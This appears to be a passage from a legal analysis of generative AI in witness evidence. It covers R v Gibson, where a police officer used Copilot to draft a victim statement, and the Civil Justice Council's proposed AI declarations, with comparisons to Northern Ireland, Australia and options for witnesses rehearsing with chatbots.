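The Court of Appeal returned to AI and witnesses on 22 September 2026 in R v Jerome Gibson, where a police officer had used a chatbot. Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property, and was sentenced to 44 months in prison. He asked for permission to appeal against the sentence. One of his grounds was that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement the officer had produced with AI.

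The officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's police interview to Copilot, quoted the sentencing guideline, and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. Dolan and Hill say the officer also wanted the statement to focus on the knife offence but cover the abuse as a whole.

The sentencing judge seems to have recognised the statement as advocacy, and took only two points from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot had not invented either point and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground failed. Bot Mutiny reports that the court dismissed Gibson's application.

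The judges were much harsher about the officer, whose use of AI they called "deplorable". They said the police must never write any witness statement "in this way", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases.

The court's words "in this way" could prohibit any use of generative AI to write a statement, or only its use to make one as persuasive as possible. Dolan and Hill prefer the narrower reading because they think the fault was corrupting the evidence and AI was only the means. The prompts support this reading. An officer who wrote the same statement by hand with the same aim would have done much the same wrong. Civil judges were criticising witness statements that read like legal argument as early as 2013, before Copilot existed.

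An officer may also write a witness's statement. Dolan and Hill explain that this is common practice, as long as the statement reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keeps to the facts. The witness must read it or hear it read, then sign it as true.

### An officer's prompt and a witness's preparation

Gibson is the Court of Appeal's strongest criticism of AI in evidence, but it has little in common with C's case beyond the use of AI.

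| | The officer in Gibson | C at Lewes |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Investigating the case | Giving evidence in it |
| Known request to the AI | The most persuasive statement possible | None, because the prompts are unknown |
| What the AI produced | A statement in the victim's name | A summary of C's account, 24 questions and suggested answers |
| Stated purpose | The highest sentence | To prepare for court |
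| Who had to assess the effect | The sentencing judge | The jury |

Unlike C, the officer worked for the state and had a professional duty to record what the victim said, regardless of the sentence that might follow. C may not have known that the law limits how a witness can prepare. The officer's purpose is also on record in the officer's own words, whereas the only evidence of C's purpose is the short explanation C gave after the download.

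A court can also discard a victim personal statement with little harm to the case, because it is not evidence of guilt and the victim can make another, whereas discarding C's evidence would have ended the prosecution. This helps explain why the Court of Appeal said that nobody should ever rely on a statement like the one in Gibson, but allowed a new jury to hear C's evidence.

The sentencing judge in Gibson relied only on points that the victim had made in her interview, and May expected a jury to compare C's answers with an earlier interview. Both approaches work only if the police recorded the witness's own words before any AI changed them.

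Officers' use of AI is easier to regulate than witnesses' use. A police force can train its officers, restrict their software, inspect their work accounts and discipline them. Witnesses use their own phones and answer to no employer for how they prepare, so the police and the CPS can do little more than warn them and ask what they have done.

The two situations would overlap if an officer advised a frightened complainant to practise with a chatbot. The defence could argue that the police had arranged the coaching, and might ask for a stay on the integrity ground as well as the fair-trial ground. The integrity argument would probably fail if the officer had not known the rule, because negligence is not enough. An officer who had taken the national training and read May's advice would find it harder to claim not to have known it.

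## Declarations and bans on AI in witness evidence

The most detailed English proposal on witnesses and AI comes from the civil courts. In January 2025 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the public body that advises on civil procedure, agreed to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. In October 2026 the group recommended that witnesses should have to declare that AI had not influenced the substance of their written statements. Some Australian courts already have rules on the same subject. None of these rules would have revealed C's preparation, because they deal with documents and C was preparing to answer questions aloud.

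### The February proposal

The Civil Justice Council group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, came out on 17 February 2026 and mainly concerned cases where a lawyer helps prepare a witness's statement. The White Book, the standard handbook on civil procedure, says the existing requirement to use the witness's own words generally appears to rule out drafting with generative AI, but no rule mentions AI directly.

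The group proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial statement. "Generating" included "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence", so a solicitor who had asked a chatbot to make a witness's account clearer could not have signed the declaration.

The proposal exempted what the group called administrative uses: correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing speech, formatting, and software that helps people with disabilities. But correcting grammar is hard to separate from rephrasing. Suppose Sam, the invented robbery witness, writes "I seen his face before he ran". Software might correct this to "I saw his face before he ran", which is harmless, or to "I had seen his face before he ran", which could suggest that she already knew him. The interim report isn't quite consistent on this. It lists grammar correction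 as exempt, but later suggests that a lawyer who used AI to improve a witness's grammar would go beyond what the stricter rules of the business and property courts allow.

The group also noticed that, even with its declaration, nobody could check whether a statement prepared with AI was misleading unless lawyers had to keep notes or a recording of their interview with the witness. The judge in Godwin v Godwin had the same difficulty when the witnesses did not produce their first drafts.

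### From the June update to the final report

The consultation closed on 14 April. By the summer the group seemed less sure that a declaration was a good idea. In an update that Reed Smith date to 30 June, it found strong agreement that lawyers' existing professional duties were enough to govern their legal drafting. It was still looking for a workable approach to witness statements and asking whether disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" the administration of justice, Local Government Lawyer reported. According to Legal Futures, it also wanted to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination already gave enough protection.

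The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than basic tasks such as correcting spelling. But it was concerned about a compulsory declaration, Legal Futures reported, partly because AI may have produced the documents a witness relies on when writing a statement. For example, an injured person might check dates against a medical note without knowing that the doctor's AI software had drafted it.

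The final report, published on 29 October, kept the declaration but reworded it. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), a witness of fact (someone who gives evidence of what they saw, heard or did) would have to declare that no AI tool used to prepare the statement had "generated or influenced its substantive content". The purpose was to protect the integrity of the evidence and keep it in the witness's own words.

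The person making the declaration had also changed. In February it was the lawyer, who might not know that a client had rewritten a draft with a chatbot at home. In the final version it is the witness, who would know about that but might not know what the solicitor's software had done to the draft afterwards. Under either version, someone could honestly sign the declaration for a statement that AI had altered. Asking both people to sign would close this gap but would add paperwork.

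### What counts as influence

Lawyers soon complained that "influenced" was unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their worry that it could cover even routine preparation and research. The working group had stressed that its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Carolino (2026) explained in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool.

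This answers part of the complaint. A witness whose word processor has built-in AI can still sign if the software only fixed spelling, and the rule will not go out of date whenever a company adds AI to a familiar program. But the rule leaves unclear how much influence is too much, and whether influence on the witness's thinking counts as well as influence on the text.

Suppose Sam sues the railway company over the poor lighting outside the station and has to write a statement. If a chatbot adds the word "clearly" to her description of the robber's face, she can't sign the declaration. It is much less clear whether she can sign if the chatbot asks whether any of the lamps were broken, and she then remembers that one was and says so in her own words. AI has affected the statement, because it contains a fact it would otherwise have lacked. But if her solicitor had asked the same neutral question,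 Sam would have had nothing to declare.

Omissions are also a problem. A chatbot might tell Sam that the drink she had with dinner is irrelevant, and she might leave it out of her statement. Every word would still be hers, but the court would be missing a fact it might well want to know.

The lawyers therefore have a fair point, though better drafting could fix much of the problem. The rule could define a statement as influenced by AI if the AI supplied or removed a fact, or changed the meaning or strength of what the witness said. It could also include examples of what does and doesn't count as influence. Sam's broken lamp would still be a hard case, and I suspect only a list could settle it.

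A clearer definition would not help a judge determine whether a declaration was true. Even if both witnesses in Godwin had signed the recommended declaration, the judge would still have had no first drafts to compare. A declaration can make a witness stop and think, and the court can hold it against a witness who lied, but a cautious judge would also want the drafts.

### Experts and lawyers' own documents

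The group treated other documents differently, and for some of them its position changed little between February and October.

| Document | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Trial statement from a witness of fact | Lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert's report | Expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | Expert declares any use that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test it |
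| Statements of case and written legal arguments | Name of the responsible lawyer | No AI declaration; existing professional duties apply |
| Documents from people without lawyers | Outside the group's remit | Urgent further work |

Experts may use AI to produce part of their evidence, as long as they say so. This is because a court wants an expert's reasoning, which the other side can examine and challenge, whereas it wants an ordinary witness's memory. The interim report cites a 2025 Bond Solon survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. It also mentions Kohls v Ellison, an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

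At least one judge acted before there was a rule. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had told experts to be open about using AI, in line with the CJC's recommendation.

The group did not propose a declaration for lawyers' own documents because the lawyer who signs them is already responsible for their accuracy. A court can criticise a lawyer who submits invented cases, make them pay costs, or refer them to their regulator. The group also thought it would soon be difficult to tell when lawyers had used AI, and feared that declarations would lead to more questions and delay. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools in its final report.

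It is as hard to tell when a witness has used AI as when anyone else has. The group evidently thought witness evidence was worth the trouble, because a court can't look up a witness's memory the way it can look up a legal citation in a law report.

The group was more sympathetic than May to people who turn to AI without a lawyer. The Civil Justice Council wrote that it would be undesirable to discourage people who represent themselves from using AI, because it may help them get access to justice. It quoted judicial guidance saying that a chatbot may be the only advice some of them receive. C, like them, had no barrister in the trial. But people who represent themselves also have to argue their case, and it is legitimate to get help with that, while C only had to say what C remembered.

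### What remains before it becomes a rule

The recommendation has no legal force yet. The working group wants the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for civil courts, to issue a practice direction (a supplement explaining how to apply those rules). It would cover witness statements, lawyers' responsibility for accuracy, and the existing penalties for misusing AI. The Committee can accept the wording, change it or decline to act. The recommendations were still with the Committee on 1 December 2026, according to the barrister Keers's *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*.

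Northern Ireland, which has its own courts, has moved faster. Its Lady Chief Justice signed a practice direction on AI on 23 November that takes effect on 6 January 2027 and includes declarations by witnesses and experts. It covers all civil proceedings in the Court of Judicature, the County Courts and the Magistrates' Courts, according to Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI*. Keers welcomes that it neither bans AI nor requires permission to use it. He worries most that people without lawyers have the same duties as everyone else but not the same means of meeting them.

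Neither the English recommendation nor the Northern Irish direction covers criminal trials. In the Republic of Ireland, the Circuit Court's direction does extend to criminal proceedings, but rape trials take place in a different court. The Irish High Court's equivalent direction is about AI in court documents, so it would not easily apply to a witness rehearsing with AI at home.

### Australian courts and English coroners

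The Supreme Court of New South Wales has a stricter rule. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary, every affidavit (a sworn written statement) or witness statement must say that AI was not used to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for a document attached to a statement, after giving details of the proposed use. The New South Wales rule prohibits using AI to generate the content of a statement, whereas the English declaration would depend on whether AI had affected the substance.

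Two other Australian courts are less restrictive. The Federal Court allows people to use AI but may require them to disclose it. The Supreme Court of Victoria asks that a witness's evidence reflect the witness's own knowledge and words, which is close to the principle behind the English rule against coaching. This principle has the advantage of applying equally to help from a chatbot, a solicitor or a relative, but a court can apply it only if it finds out about the help.

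Some English coroners have also written directions on AI. Dolan and Hill reproduce one set, which begins with confidentiality and uploading documents to AI systems. They say coroners are responding to AI-generated submissions, which are often very long and repetitive, and cite irrelevant or non-existent cases. These submissions are arguments about a death, so they raise a different problem from a witness learning an answer.

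Dolan and Hill also mention that the House of Lords now asks people who send written evidence to its committees to say if they have used AI. Asking witnesses to disclose AI use may work better than asking them to deny it. Someone who isn't sure what "influenced" means can write "I used ChatGPT to shorten my first draft" and leave the judge to decide whether it matters.

### The rules applied to the Lewes case

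C's main account was a police interview, recorded years before C apparently used AI. May mentions no written statement that C prepared for the trial. The table assumes that each rule applies in the Crown Court, although most of them do not.

| Rule | Would it have revealed the AI documents? |
|---|---|
| CJC declaration | No, because C could truthfully have said that AI had not influenced the interview |
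| New South Wales ban | No, for the same reason |
| Federal Court disclosure | Probably not, because nobody was planning to put the AI documents before the court |
| Victoria's "own knowledge and words" | No, although it gives a standard for judging C's answers once the documents were found |
| Coroners' directions | No, because C was not making submissions |

A declaration might even have made things worse. If the jurors had heard, truthfully, that AI played no part in C's account, they could easily have made the mistake of assuming that this covered the answers in cross-examination too.

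A declaration made at the time of an interview or first statement would also give later courts firmer evidence that the early account was free of AI. May's reasoning relied on C's interview being older than the AI documents, which the court could not confirm. Such a declaration would matter most for witnesses such as Sam, whose first account to the police may be in writing.

The smart glasses case, UAB v Oneta, shows the same limit in civil proceedings. An AI declaration on the witness's written statement would not have covered the help he received while giving evidence, or the people who had prepared the statement for him.

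### What could reach a witness like C

A rule that covered C's use of AI would have to address preparation for questioning, and there are at least three ways to do that. The simplest is for the police and the CPS to give witnesses a standard warning not to discuss the events, or their answers about them, with AI. Witnesses could still ask a chatbot how a court works.

Printing a warning costs almost nothing. A jury might sympathise with a witness who did not know about the rule against coaching, but a witness who had signed a warning would find it much harder to explain a list of suggested answers. The warning may also give the idea to people who had never thought of practising with a chatbot. A court would still depend on luck, as it did at Lewes, to find out who had ignored the warning.

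The second option is for the side calling a witness to ask, before the witness gives evidence, whether any person or program has suggested how to answer questions about the events. Including people would avoid any argument about whether an AI or a human wrote the answers. C apparently readily admitted using AI, so there is a reasonable chance that the question would have revealed it. If the prosecution had asked a few weeks before the trial, the defence would have had time to take the AI documents into account when planning its case.

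A witness who says at a meeting in March that they have not used AI to prepare may still open a chatbot the night before giving evidence in June. Someone would have to ask again on the day, and if the witness then said yes, the trial could be delayed while the lawyers read the conversations.

Honest witnesses would also lose the most privacy. A complainant who declared using AI would have to hand over personal conversations, while one who lied would probably keep them private. Unless judges kept the resulting search narrow, complainants who had used AI would have a strong reason to deny it.

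The question would also affect the two sides unequally. The prosecution has to disclose an answer that might help the defence, but the defence has no general duty to disclose damaging material about its own witnesses. Either the judge would have to ask every witness, or the rule would need a special duty like the one Momodou placed on defence lawyers who arrange witness training. Either approach would have to exclude a defendant's conversations with their own lawyer.

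The third option is to offer witnesses something better than a commercial chatbot. The law already allows the CPS or the Witness Service to provide an approved film, booklet or practice session in which a barrister questions somebody about an invented event. But in-person practice would be expensive. At the rate rape cases reached the Crown Court in spring 2026, one hour with a lawyer for each complainant would take more than a thousand hours a quarter, not counting preparation or other witnesses.

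An approved chatbot would cost less per person and could meet the conditions in Momodou fairly well. It could use only invented facts, stop as soon as a witness mentioned their own case, and keep a full record. But someone would have to test that it did stop, and update it when the law changed. A witness who wanted to know what the defence would ask might also find the refusal frustrating and use an ordinary chatbot instead.

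I would start with the warning and the question, both covering only help with answers about the events, and add a short approved film. I would try this with rape complainants, because the CPS already offers them a meeting before trial. At that meeting, staff could show the film, explain why practising the real answers is a problem, and ask whether the complainant has already done it.
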